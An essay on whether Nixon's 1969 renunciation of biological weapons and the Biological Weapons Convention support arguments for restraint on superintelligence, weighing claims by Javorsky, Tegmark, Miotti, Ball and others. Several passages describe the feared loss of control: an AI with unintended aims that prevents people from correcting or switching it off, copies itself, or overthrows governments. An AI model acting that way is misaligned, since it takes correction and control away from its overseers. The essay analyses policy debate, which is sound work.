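# The 1969 Biological Weapons Renunciation as an Analogy in Arguments for AI Restraint

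## What the United States renounced in 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use living organisms such as bacteria or viruses to cause disease. He asked no other country for anything in return. In April 1972 the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington. People who want governments to hold back from the most powerful AI systems now cite both events as evidence that governments can do so.

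In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One* (2023), Emilia Javorsky made a typical version of the argument. Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that Cold War leaders saw biological weapons as "uncontrollable, yet highly accessible, technologies" and "a threat to humanity itself", not as a way to win an arms race. She wanted the world to come together over AI in the same way. Others doubt that the two cases have much in common. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, considers calls for international AI agreements premature. He writes that AI "is not a weapon", while biological weapons are awkward ones, easy to make and liable to infect the attacker. Whether the precedent supports the argument depends first on what the United States gave up, and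 short accounts omit much of that.

### The announcement and its limits

In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might start global epidemics and affect the health of future generations. The United States would therefore renounce the use of biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating. It would limit its biological programmes to defensive research on immunisation and on controlling the spread of disease, and the Defense Department would recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks.

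Writers on AI borrow the reason Nixon gave, the uncontrollability rationale. It holds that nobody can confine a weapon's effects to the enemy, so the side using it may suffer as well. Nixon hedged this with "potentially", but retellings tend to drop the qualifier. Javorsky, for example, calls the weapons uncontrollable. The review behind Nixon's decision had also found that the weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage.

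A written version of Nixon's remarks, the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), came out the same day and is reprinted in the Public Papers of the Presidents. It contains a passage that he left out of the spoken version. In it he assured the public that neither the new policy nor support for a treaty would leave the country open to surprise by "an enemy who does not observe these rational restraints", and that American intelligence would keep watching what other states did. Nixon hoped that other states would follow, but the White House had considered that a rival might carry on, and it went ahead without waiting for them. This makes 1969 a case of unilateral restraint, meaning that a state holds back without any promise that its rivals will do the same.

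The detailed terms are in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), a top-secret order that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, sent round the government that day. It confined the biological programme to defensive research and development, but scientists could still study the offensive aspects of biological agents where they needed to know what to defend against. This exception is hard to avoid, because a vaccine or detector is useful only against the agents an attacker might choose, and finding out which those are requires thinking like the attacker. But it also means that whether work was permitted depended partly on the researcher's purpose, which an outsider cannot easily see.

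The memorandum let the United States keep its chemical weapons to deter chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. It reaffirmed that the country would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons and extended the pledge to incapacitating ones. Stocks overseas could stay where they were, except on Okinawa. The pledge did not cover tear gas or herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. Nixon also promised to send the Senate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war and which the United States had never ratified. The memorandum directed the State Department to prepare a statement that the Protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

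The United States now had separate policies for chemical and biological weapons. It reserved the right to use nerve gas if an enemy used it first. It would not respond to an anthrax attack with anthrax, though it still had chemical and nuclear weapons to respond with. Kissinger's memorandum also replaced the joint term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" with "Chemical Warfare Program" and "Biological Research Program".

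### What the programme held

The biological programme dated from the Second World War, but the United States had never had a fully developed policy for it, according to *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a report that government departments wrote jointly for the review. Nixon, who had sat on the National Security Council for eight years as Eisenhower's vice-president, remembered the subject as "taboo" there.

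The Army did its research at Fort Detrick in Maryland and made agents in bulk at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. By the end of the 1960s it had developed weapons from the bacteria that cause anthrax, tularaemia, brucellosis and Q fever, and from the virus of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease of horses that also infects people. Anthrax and tularaemia could kill, while the others would mostly have put people out of action for days or weeks. The Army also had botulinum toxin, a staphylococcal toxin that causes violent sickness, and fungi for destroying wheat and rice crops.

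The stocks were tiny by weight beside the American chemical arsenal, which ran to tens of thousands of tonnes, but a small quantity of dried bacteria can infect a great many people, and a working plant can always make more. More importantly, none of the diseases on the list passes readily from one person to another. The encephalitis virus can spread through mosquitoes, but a cloud of anthrax spores mostly infects only the people who breathe it in. Nixon's warning about global epidemics therefore applied more to biological warfare in general than to the American arsenal.

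After the renunciation, the United States gave up its biological weapons but kept some of its laboratories and expertise for defensive research. The U.S. Army's history of its biological work covers "Disarmament and Phase Down" from 1969 to 1972 and a Biological Defense Research Program from 1973 on.

### From the review to the treaty

Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, started the process in the spring of 1969 with a memorandum urging Kissinger to have the National Security Council review the chemical and biological programmes immediately. The memorandum is the first entry in the State Department's calendar of documents, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. By then, incidents in testing, transport, disposal and overseas storage had made the programmes a public embarrassment, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam added to the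 controversy. The review began in May and took about six months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the President's science advisers contributed to it. The departments' joint report is dated 10 November, the Council met the following week, and Nixon made his announcement a week after that.

Neither Nixon's remarks nor Kissinger's memorandum mentioned toxin weapons, which use poisons made by organisms. These weapons fell between Nixon's two categories because the poisons come from living things but are not alive themselves, and do not multiply or spread from person to person. In February 1970 the White House renounced toxin weapons too.

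Britain had presented a draft ban on biological warfare to the disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1969, and by Nixon's account only Canada had backed it before he spoke. Nixon gave American support to its "principles and objectives", while the written statement added that the United States would want to clarify some provisions to ensure the necessary safeguards. The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, but accepted a separate biological one in 1971. The BWC opened for signature in April 1972, the Senate approved it unanimously in 1974, and it entered into force in March 1975. It was the first agreement after 1945 to abolish a whole class of weapons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how states might design and leave AI treaties, counts 189 parties to the BWC today. The treaty has no end date, though a state may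 withdraw, and it provides for no inspections.

### How an argument from precedent works

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars use the international bodies for civil aviation, climate science and particle physics as models for AI institutions. When they consider agreements on military AI, they draw on the history of arms control, including the BWC. The argument for restraint extends the biological case from military uses of AI to building the most capable systems for any purpose.

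The analogy compares a source case that has already happened, the American decision of 1969, with a target case that people have yet to decide, whether to build the most powerful AI. It uses a shared feature, uncontrollability, to apply the conclusion from the first case to the second. In full, the argument is that the United States gave up a weapon because it could not control the consequences, that advanced AI would also have consequences nobody could control, and that states can therefore give up advanced AI.

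An opponent can attack the argument from uncontrollability at several points. Uncontrollability may not have moved the United States to renounce biological weapons, in which case the analogy gives no reason to expect it to lead to restraint on AI. Advanced AI may turn out to be controllable, or governments may believe that it is, which would affect their decisions in the same way. Or both technologies may be uncontrollable but differ in something that matters more, such as how badly states want them. Nixon's announcement offers a first rough test of the reasoning, since he gave up biological weapons and kept chemical ones on the same morning, and spoke of uncontrollable consequences only for biological weapons.

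The 1969 renunciation is enough to refute the claim that powerful states never abandon weapons they have already built, but it does not show that states are likely to do so with AI. Judging that likelihood would require knowing how often states have faced a comparable choice and kept the weapon, and a single case does not provide that information.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which would include science, planning, persuasion and writing software. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. When today's systems do something wrong, engineers can usually retrain them or switch them off. The worry is about a system that is capable enough to prevent this and has aims its makers did not intend.

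In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that developers do not understand how AI systems work inside because they grow them from huge quantities of data instead of writing them line by line. He also argues that a superintelligent system would be an agent pursuing its own objectives, whereas a nuclear weapon is a tool that people use. He uses nuclear non-proliferation as his precedent, not the biological case.

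The word "uncontrollable" means something different in arguments about AI than it did in 1969. Nixon was describing the consequences of using biological weapons. A pathogen has no aims, and the fear was that once released it would spread where nobody wanted it to. The fear about superintelligence is that the system itself might act against the people trying to stop it. The second danger is arguably graver, and an advocate can say that a government that drew back from the first has even more reason to draw back from the second. But the dangers are different, and a government could take one seriously and dismiss the other.

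### One decision and one treaty

Much of the writing on AI treats the 1969 renunciation and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as a single event. Javorsky credits the treaty and doesn't mention the renunciation. She writes that the leaders who made the treaty saw biological weapons as uncontrollable, but that language is Nixon's from 1969. The treaty's preamble doesn't use it, and instead describes the use of such weapons as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind".

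The renunciation and the BWC support different claims. The renunciation was a unilateral US decision that bound no other country, and because Nixon made it on his own authority, a later president could in principle have reversed it the same way. It shows that a state can give up weapons without requiring others to do the same. The BWC is a legal commitment among states, several of which were preparing for war with one another when they signed. It shows that rivals can agree on a ban, but not that they will all comply, since the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

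Campaigners cite either the BWC or Nixon's decision, depending on what they are arguing for. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for governments to negotiate an international agreement on what AI must never do, cites the BWC alongside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as "proving that cooperation is possible despite mutual distrust and hostility". Nixon's decision is not relevant to that argument. Javorsky's own organisation, the Future of Life Institute, has also told the story of the decision. Its 2019 podcast *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* features an interview with Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had worked with the US government towards the renunciation. Somebody who thinks the United States should stop short of superintelligence whatever China does has to rely on Nixon's decision, because the treaty offers no example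 of a state going first.

The order of events complicates the use of the treaty as an analogy. By the time the BWC opened for signature, the United States had already renounced its biological and toxin weapons and begun to destroy them, so the treaty required it to give up almost nothing more. The BWC was an agreement between two rivals, one of which had already stopped competing. A treaty between the United States and China on superintelligence would have to be negotiated without that prior step if companies in both countries were still competing to build more capable systems, as they are now.

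## The argument that states give up weapons they cannot control

A government that gives up a weapon for its own safety does not need its rivals to agree to anything. On this reading of 1969, Nixon ended the biological programme because it threatened Americans, much as a householder throws out a leaking gas heater without asking what the neighbours have in their kitchens. In its best form the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

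1. A weapon that its owner cannot control endangers the owner.
2. Governments can recognise this danger.
3. A government that recognises it will give the weapon up in its own interest, even if its rivals keep theirs.
4. Superintelligence would be beyond its builder's control, so it would endanger its builder.
5. Persuasion can therefore bring governments to give up superintelligence, even if their rivals carry on.

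The 1969 renunciation is evidence that governments can recognise the danger of a weapon they cannot control and act on it unilaterally. It has no bearing on whether people could control a superintelligent system, so advocates of AI restraint have to establish that separately. The conclusion also allows that governments may need persuading, which took years in the case of biological weapons.

### Blowback and spread

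Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist whom the Future of Life Institute interviewed in 2019, did much of the persuading. In the early 1960s he spent a summer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and visited Fort Detrick. He asked his guide there about a seven-storey building with false windows, and learned that the Army made anthrax in it. When he asked why, the guide told him that biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was backwards. He reasoned that a country with nuclear weapons should want weapons of mass destruction to be too expensive for anyone else to afford, so it would be foolish to pioneer a cheap one.

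That is a worry about spread, whereas Nixon's rationale concerned blowback on the side that used the weapon. Meselson also mentions blowback, noting that Army officers disliked biological weapons partly because their own soldiers might catch the disease. Other writers give blowback more weight. According to *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, experts have long thought biological weapons inefficient, unpredictable and more likely to harm the user than the target.

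Blowback and spread give a government different reasons to stop. If its own germs might infect its own troops, destroying them makes it safer whatever other countries do. If the danger is that other countries will copy the weapon, stopping helps only as far as it keeps them from getting it. Meselson, one of the main advocates of the renunciation, did not regard American restraint as enough. He wanted the United States to give up the weapons so that it could act against any country that did not, which he thought it could hardly do while making them itself. It also needed a treaty to do this.

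Javorsky's phrase for biological weapons, "uncontrollable, yet highly accessible", covers both dangers. She also writes that the superpowers agreed that creating these weapons "was not in anyone's best interest", which is the self-interest argument at its plainest. But she names none of the leaders she has in mind and cites no record of what they thought. Nor did she ask for anything like a renunciation of AI. She was writing in support of an open letter that called for a six-month pause on developing more powerful systems, during which governments would start to regulate them. A pause with an end date asks much less of a state than Nixon's decision did. (Her further claim, that the ban left civilian biology free to flourish, belongs to the case for a treaty.)

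Both dangers have a counterpart in AI. Loss of control corresponds to blowback. On spread, Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips may within a few years reduce the resources needed to build superintelligence, and that terrorists and other small groups might eventually be able to build it. He therefore argues for acting soon, while the work still needs enormous data centres that outsiders can see.

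### Tegmark on germs, drones and superintelligence

In the 2019 interview with Meselson, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, applied the biological case to lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. He said that people praise these weapons for being cheap, but that Meselson had shown cheapness was a reason to ban a weapon. He also described the biological arms race that the world had avoided, in which one superpower would have outdone the other and germ weapons would have ended up on the black market.

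Meselson agreed only in part. He said that even one autonomous weapon could do great harm in a terrorist's hands, but he was not sure that anyone could stop such weapons. Military planners wanted them, and armies were already moving towards them in small steps through drones. Biological weapons had been easier to single out, he said, because stones, arrows, bullets and all other weapons developed from hitting a man with a fist, while poison and disease did not. Tegmark conceded that drawing the boundary would be harder for autonomous weapons.

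The difficulty is at least as great for superintelligence, because companies approach it by improving products they already sell. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated Tegmark in late 2025 on the podcast Cognitive Revolution, in an episode titled *Superintelligence*. Ball said that a ban would in practice mean picking a model number, with regulators permitting GPT-6 and forbidding GPT-7. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. He said it could require companies to show that their systems were safe, as drug makers must, and that an uncontrollable system would fail.

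By then Tegmark had a self-interest argument specifically about AI, which he set out in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay arguing against a coalition of democracies hurrying to build powerful AI before China does. In an arms race, he writes, the winner ends up better off than the loser, but in what he calls a suicide race, both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. He considers the contest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, a suicide race because he thinks researchers are closer to building it than to controlling it. He used the phrase again a month later in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), after a commission reporting to Congress had recommended a government programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the wartime atomic bomb project.

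Tegmark's alternative in *The Hopium Wars* begins with each country acting alone. He wants governments to promote what he calls tool AI, controllable systems that help with particular tasks, and to set safety standards that no uncontrollable system could meet. He expects them to do so out of self-interest, as they did with medicines and aircraft. Once the United States and China had each adopted such standards, he argues, they would have reason to harmonise them and to press other countries to follow. Restraint on biological weapons developed in the same order, and Tegmark had heard that story from Meselson five years earlier, but he doesn't mention it in the essay. He cites regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration as precedents instead.

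The argument is weak on whether China would act in the same way, a point Tegmark addressed in the debate with Ball. He distinguished a race for economic and military dominance, which countries can win with tools they control, from the race to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party prizes control and would never let a Chinese company build something that might overthrow it. As evidence, he repeated Elon Musk's story of telling senior Chinese officials in the spring of 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would run the country in the Party's place. In the story, the officials looked dismayed. Tegmark added that China issued its first AI regulations within about a month.

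The story is second-hand, and its chronology doesn't fit, since Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms had come into force in 2022. It does illustrate how a government might come to see the danger. But the officials had apparently not thought of the danger until a visitor pointed it out, which suggests that a state can be far into building something before it asks whether it could stay in control.

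Ball did not think Tegmark had shown that the danger was real. He thought that by about 2030 AI systems might have largely solved mathematics and be speeding up AI research without posing the threats Tegmark feared. He put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 per cent, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot, while Tegmark put it above 90 per cent if AI went unregulated. Ball also suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government. This too is an argument from self-interest, but Ball used it against a ban, since a law adds little if companies will hold back for their own sake.

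A supporter of Tegmark can answer that companies are already racing. According to *The Hopium Wars*, advocates of a fast Western lead accept that smarter-than-human systems could take over, and disagree only in predicting that they will stay in control. Somebody who expects to keep control does not think of the race as suicide. So to see a reason for restraint, a government has to understand that an uncontrollable system would be dangerous and also believe that its own system would be uncontrollable.

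### Racing as a danger to the racer

Other writers reach the same conclusion as Tegmark without the biological weapons analogy. Miotti states the self-interest premise most directly. He argues that if a technology could defeat the security forces of every government, each country would be safer if nobody built it, and he applies this to a country's own developers as well as its rivals. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home, work to prevent it elsewhere and build an international agreement.

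Miotti defends his nuclear precedent by pointing out that sceptics doubted non-proliferation too, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This supports his claim that rivals can manage a shared danger, but it is poor evidence for self-restraint, because the nuclear powers kept their own arsenals while trying to stop other countries from acquiring them. The 1969 renunciation is a closer parallel to the domestic ban that Miotti asks the United States to adopt first.

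In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the United States and China would each hurt themselves by racing, because a race carries three dangers. A country may lose the race. The race may start a war, because each side will struggle to judge the other's strength and may fear a sudden shift in power. Or people may lose control of the technology, which would harm the winner as well.

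They argue that the race itself makes loss of control more likely. Developing AGI is quicker and easier without regard for safety, so the least careful competitor may build it first. Racing leaves less time and money for research on giving AI systems the aims their designers intend. Secrecy hampers public debate and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. Companies and governments that fear falling behind may loosen restraints they would otherwise keep. A state that slows down therefore benefits itself, because whoever builds AGI is more likely to know how to control it.

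Rendall and colleagues draw on *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They cite it on the risk that a rival would attack to stop the leader, the pressure to loosen restraints, and the danger that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. A citizen could accept this last argument while being quite confident that engineers will solve the control problem.

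Rendall and colleagues support the idea of helping a rival out of self-interest with a nuclear example, not a biological one. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state would gain if its rival lost control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share whatever it learns about keeping such systems safe. They bring up biological warfare to make a different point, that people can be wrong to dismiss a danger they find hard to conceive of.

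They are less confident that governments will recognise the danger. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and they expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to treat it as science fiction. They also doubt that the Trump administration much cares whether a superintelligent system would have the right aims. In 1969, by contrast, officials could draw on 25 years of American work on biological weapons.

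### Doing without trust and inspectors

A state that gives up a weapon for its own reasons avoids the two hardest parts of arms control, which are trusting its rival's promises and verifying that they are kept. It can also act quickly, as Nixon did years before the treaty entered into force.

Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, examine this kind of action and use the 1969 renunciation as one of three cases. The study is not about AI. They find that states often act alone when they cannot yet act jointly. They write that even a step a government takes entirely out of self-interest can improve relations between states.

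Another of their cases shows what was unusual about Nixon's decision. In July 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August until the new year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. Gorbachev's offer lapsed because the United States did not accept it, whereas Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without conditions, so a Soviet refusal to follow could not restart it.

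Bidgood and Revill also note that rivals may dismiss a unilateral step as propaganda and usually have no agreed way to check it, and that the government that took it can change its mind. If a government wants others to reciprocate, they advise it to choose steps that are hard to reverse and involve enough sacrifice to prove that it is serious. That advice fits awkwardly with the argument from self-interest, because a rival learns less from seeing a government give up a weapon that is worth little to it.

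Superintelligence also differs from anthrax in how much a country can protect itself by giving it up alone. Once the United States had destroyed its germ weapons, it no longer risked harming itself with them, even though Soviet weapons could still be dangerous. But if the United States alone stopped developing superintelligence, a Chinese laboratory could still lose control of a superintelligent system and harm Americans along with everyone else.

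One reply follows from Tegmark's definition of a suicide race, which both sides lose if anyone finishes. A country gains nothing by finishing such a race first, so it may as well stop and hope that its rival does too. This reasoning works if the government is almost certain that any builder would lose control. A government that gives its own engineers a fair chance of keeping control has a reason to continue, because it would rather take that chance itself than leave it to a rival. So the premise that states will stop even if their rivals continue requires a much firmer belief about AI than it did about germs.

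A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* objected that the winning move was agreement, which is different from not playing. Most of the advocates seem to largely accept this. Tegmark expects national standards to lead to co-operation. Miotti wants satellites to watch data centres, and export controls or sanctions against any country that breaks ranks. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious actor may decide the outcome for everyone, and they recommend co-operation alongside unilateral work on safety. These writers think a state would want to stop out of self-interest, but they still look for some assurance about what other states will do.

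### Who cites the renunciation

Few people who argue for restraint on AI go back to 1969. The Future of Life Institute's podcast recounts the renunciation, but there Tegmark applies the biological ban to autonomous weapons and does not propose a ban on superintelligence. Javorsky and the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite only the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (*Orbis*, 2022) likewise takes the biological and chemical weapons conventions as its precedents, in a history of regulation that starts with the atomic bomb. Miotti, Rendall and colleagues, and Tegmark's 2024 essay use neither the renunciation nor the biological treaty.

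*Restricting dangerous research* reviews how governments might discourage or prohibit some kinds of AI research, and covers cryptography as well as nuclear, chemical and biological work. In 1954 the United States classed cryptography as a munition, which put it under the same export controls as tanks and missiles. Governments make such rules to keep a useful technology from other countries while continuing to use it themselves. Nixon's decision applied to his own government, unlike most of the precedents that people cite for AI.

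None of these writers sets out the whole argument, from the uncontrollable weapon through the renunciation to superintelligence. They supply parts of it, and the link to 1969 is the part they develop least. For the renunciation to support the conclusion, several things have to be true of the history:

- Nixon and his advisers believed that biological weapons endangered the United States itself.
- This belief led them to renounce the weapons, more than the weapons' small military value or the political trouble they were causing.
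- The United States gave up something that it would otherwise have had good reason to keep.
- It acted without counting on the Soviet Union to follow, and it kept to its decision afterwards.
- Soviet leaders saw the weapons in the same way, as Javorsky's account of the two superpowers requires.
- Other states that found a weapon uncontrollable have also given it up for that reason, so that 1969 was not a one-off.

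## The argument that rival powers can agree on a ban

A treaty addresses the worry that a rival will keep developing a dangerous technology, because each side gives it up on condition that the other does the same. People who want a treaty on AI cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States and the Soviet Union both joined while they were aiming nuclear missiles at each other.

### The Red Lines campaign

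Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the United Nations General Assembly. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross and on ways to enforce them. The four-paragraph appeal does not mention biological weapons. In the FAQ on the campaign's website, however, the organisers write that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the BWC were "negotiated and ratified at the height of the Cold War", and they take this as proof that hostile states can cooperate.

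One case is enough to show that rivals can agree on a ban, and the organisers also give a reason to expect another such agreement. They call red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, since even governments that compete over everything else want to avoid a disaster that would cross their borders. This fits the Cold War, when the superpowers did not have to trust each other, or stop competing in missiles and submarines, to sign a treaty banning biological weapons. Likewise, the United States and China could keep competing over chips and markets and still both ban AI systems that nobody could switch off.

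Of the eight agreements the organisers list, the BWC is the only one in which both superpowers accepted the same ban on a weapon during the Cold War, so few of the others help with this point. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. The treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons went ahead without the largest military powers, as the organisers acknowledge. They have since added the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks, but states concluded it after the Soviet Union collapsed. The others concern the ozone layer, human cloning and the high seas, and the cloning declaration is not binding.

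Every item on the list is also an agreement that states reached. A fair estimate of the odds of agreement would have to count failures too, such as the Soviet Union's refusal of the 1946 United States proposal for international control of atomic energy. The research agenda *AI Red Lines* lists as an open question why states adopted some agreements quickly and others slowly.

"The height of the Cold War" is also a loose description. Diplomats settled the text of the BWC in 1971, and Nixon signed limits on nuclear missiles in Moscow in May 1972, six weeks after the convention opened for signature. US-Soviet relations were much warmer than during the Berlin and Cuban crises a decade earlier. An advocate could reply that the two countries were still hostile enough for the analogy to hold, since American troops were fighting in Vietnam against an army with Soviet weapons.

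Other things helped besides better relations. *Biological Weapons*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, attributes the breakthrough partly to Nixon's renunciation and partly to the British idea of separating biological weapons from chemical ones. Negotiators started with the weapon that states would give up more easily and left the harder one for later. AI negotiators could use the same approach, and the Red Lines organisers seem to be following something like it. They do not insist on any particular limits, but their examples start with a ban on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons, a principle that the United States and China accepted in 2024. The examples closest to superintelligence are bans on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and on systems that people could not immediately shut down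 after losing control of them. But starting with the easy part can delay the hard part for a long time, as it did when the chemical treaty came 21 years after the biological one.

Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, think fear can lead governments to address the harder questions. They write that arms control and environmental rules won support only once societies understood how large the threat was, and they attribute the BWC to pressure from governments, scientists and public health organisations. They also note that Washington and Beijing each worry that holding back would give the other an advantage. Their subject is military AI, and they dismiss the idea of machines deciding to exterminate humanity as a fantasy, so the precedent appeals even to people who do not share the fear behind the case against superintelligence.

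People who propose a treaty on superintelligence itself often prefer nuclear precedents. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the US–Soviet nuclear agreements and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as analogies. Most of those agreements gave each side some way to check on the other, which the BWC does not.

### Whether a ban protects a science

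Javorsky also claims that biology did better because of the BWC. Introducing a 2021 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms*, she said that people celebrate biotechnology for cures and vaccines "arguably due to" the early decision to stigmatise its use as a weapon. She was less tentative in her 2023 article, writing that the pause in the biological arms race let research develop at a responsible pace while scientists and regulators set strict standards.

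Nuclear power is her contrasting case. She writes that it is more than 600 times safer than oil, measured in deaths, but that most governments shun it because people "met the wrong member of the family first", meaning the bomb. Others at the institute had made a similar argument before her. Its open letter against autonomous weapons, launched in July 2015 and since signed by 4,667 AI researchers, warned that such weapons could tarnish the field and set off a backlash against its useful applications. This argument gives a ban some appeal to people who care more about AI's benefits than its dangers.

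Javorsky cites the mRNA vaccines that scientists developed at record speed during the COVID-19 pandemic and a "bio-economy" that runs from clean energy to agriculture. These examples show that biology flourished after 1972. To show that it flourished because of the treaty, she would need to compare it with a science whose weapons states could still legally make, such as chemistry before 1993. Everyone knew about poison gas after the First World War, but no treaty forbade states to make chemical weapons until that year, and the chemical and drug industries grew enormously in the meantime.

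The dates don't fit the nuclear half of the comparison. Countries built reactors fastest in the 1960s and 1970s, when memories of Hiroshima were fresher than they are now, and about thirty countries still run them. Javorsky herself says Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed the chance of wide acceptance. Both were accidents at civilian power stations, and a ban on nuclear weapons would have prevented neither, so her account supports safety engineering more than arms control.

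Biology may also have had a good reputation simply because the public learned about its medical benefits before its weapons. Penicillin and the polio vaccine were famous by the mid-1950s, when the American germ weapons programme was still secret. If first impressions matter as much as Javorsky thinks, that secrecy helped biology make a good one well before the treaty.

In the summer of 1974 an international group of biologists published a letter asking colleagues to suspend potentially dangerous experiments in genetic engineering, which the Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) describes as a first in the history of science. Researchers largely observed the pause until scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following year. The pause is a good precedent for scientists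 who want to restrain their own field, but it was voluntary, lasted only several months, involved few laboratories, and owed little to the BWC.

Article X of the treaty could have helped civilian science, because it obliges members to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. But the treaty has no institution to define this duty, so each state decides for itself what the duty covers, according to *BWC Article X* (2025), a paper on how to strengthen the provision. The Nation's *The Fight to Ban Chemical Warfare Helped Us Battle Covid-19* describes a more informal benefit, arguing that what people learned from controlling poison weapons also applies to controlling natural epidemics. The article is partly a tribute to Julian Perry Robinson, a British chemist who worked for decades with Meselson for treaties against such weapons and who died of COVID-19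 in 2020.

The most important protection is probably in Article I, which bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax to make a vaccine but may not grow it by the tonne to put in bombs. Because the ban depends on purpose, it permits nearly all of biology. A ban on autonomous weapons could work in roughly the same way, by forbidding one use of AI and leaving the rest alone. A ban on superintelligence would forbid building something whatever its purpose, including curing disease. Javorsky's claim therefore suits the cause she was promoting in 2021 better than a halt to the most capable systems.

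### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons cited the biological weapons ban years before anyone used it in the debate over superintelligence. They also borrowed some of the methods of the scientists who had opposed germ weapons, so their campaign is the closest thing to an earlier test of the treaty argument.

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes addressing diplomats in Geneva in 2015. They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as landmines. He did not think appeals to morality would move governments that doubted one another's morals, so he appealed to their interests. He told them that a flying robot smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person with three grams of explosive, and that a shipping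 container might hold a million of them. None would need its own operator, so whoever owned the container could launch them all. Russell was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, and unpopular with the Americans and the British.

Russell replied to the Americans and the British that they had accepted this argument before. In 1966 American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. Russell writes that Nixon became convinced the weapons would make the United States less safe and renounced them, while Britain helped start the negotiations for a treaty. In June 2023 he told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the AI community was making "the same argument that the biologists used", and that a small autonomous weapon might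 cost as little as a landmine, about £6 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

Russell, like Meselson, worried that the weapons would spread. He conceded to the Lords that nobody could contain the software. A ban would cover the physical weapons, because a factory making millions of them would be hard to hide. He also wanted human-piloted drones to have a physical gap between the onboard computer and the firing circuit, so that their owners could not make them autonomous by updating the software after the inspectors had left.

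A class paper written in December 2021 about Nixon's decision focuses more on how the scientists won. Thousands of them signed the 1966 petition, but Johnson gave no public answer and policy did not change. The student credits an accident and the publicity that followed with creating the opening. In 1968 nerve agent drifted from an Army test site in Utah and killed about 3,000 sheep. NBC broadcast a documentary on the weapons in February 1969, and in April the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned Meselson, who had to explain some of the basics to the senators. The student concludes that public pressure made Nixon look at the subject, and that scientists with access to the White House then persuaded him he could do without germ weapons. The student hopes autonomous weapons will be given up in the same way.

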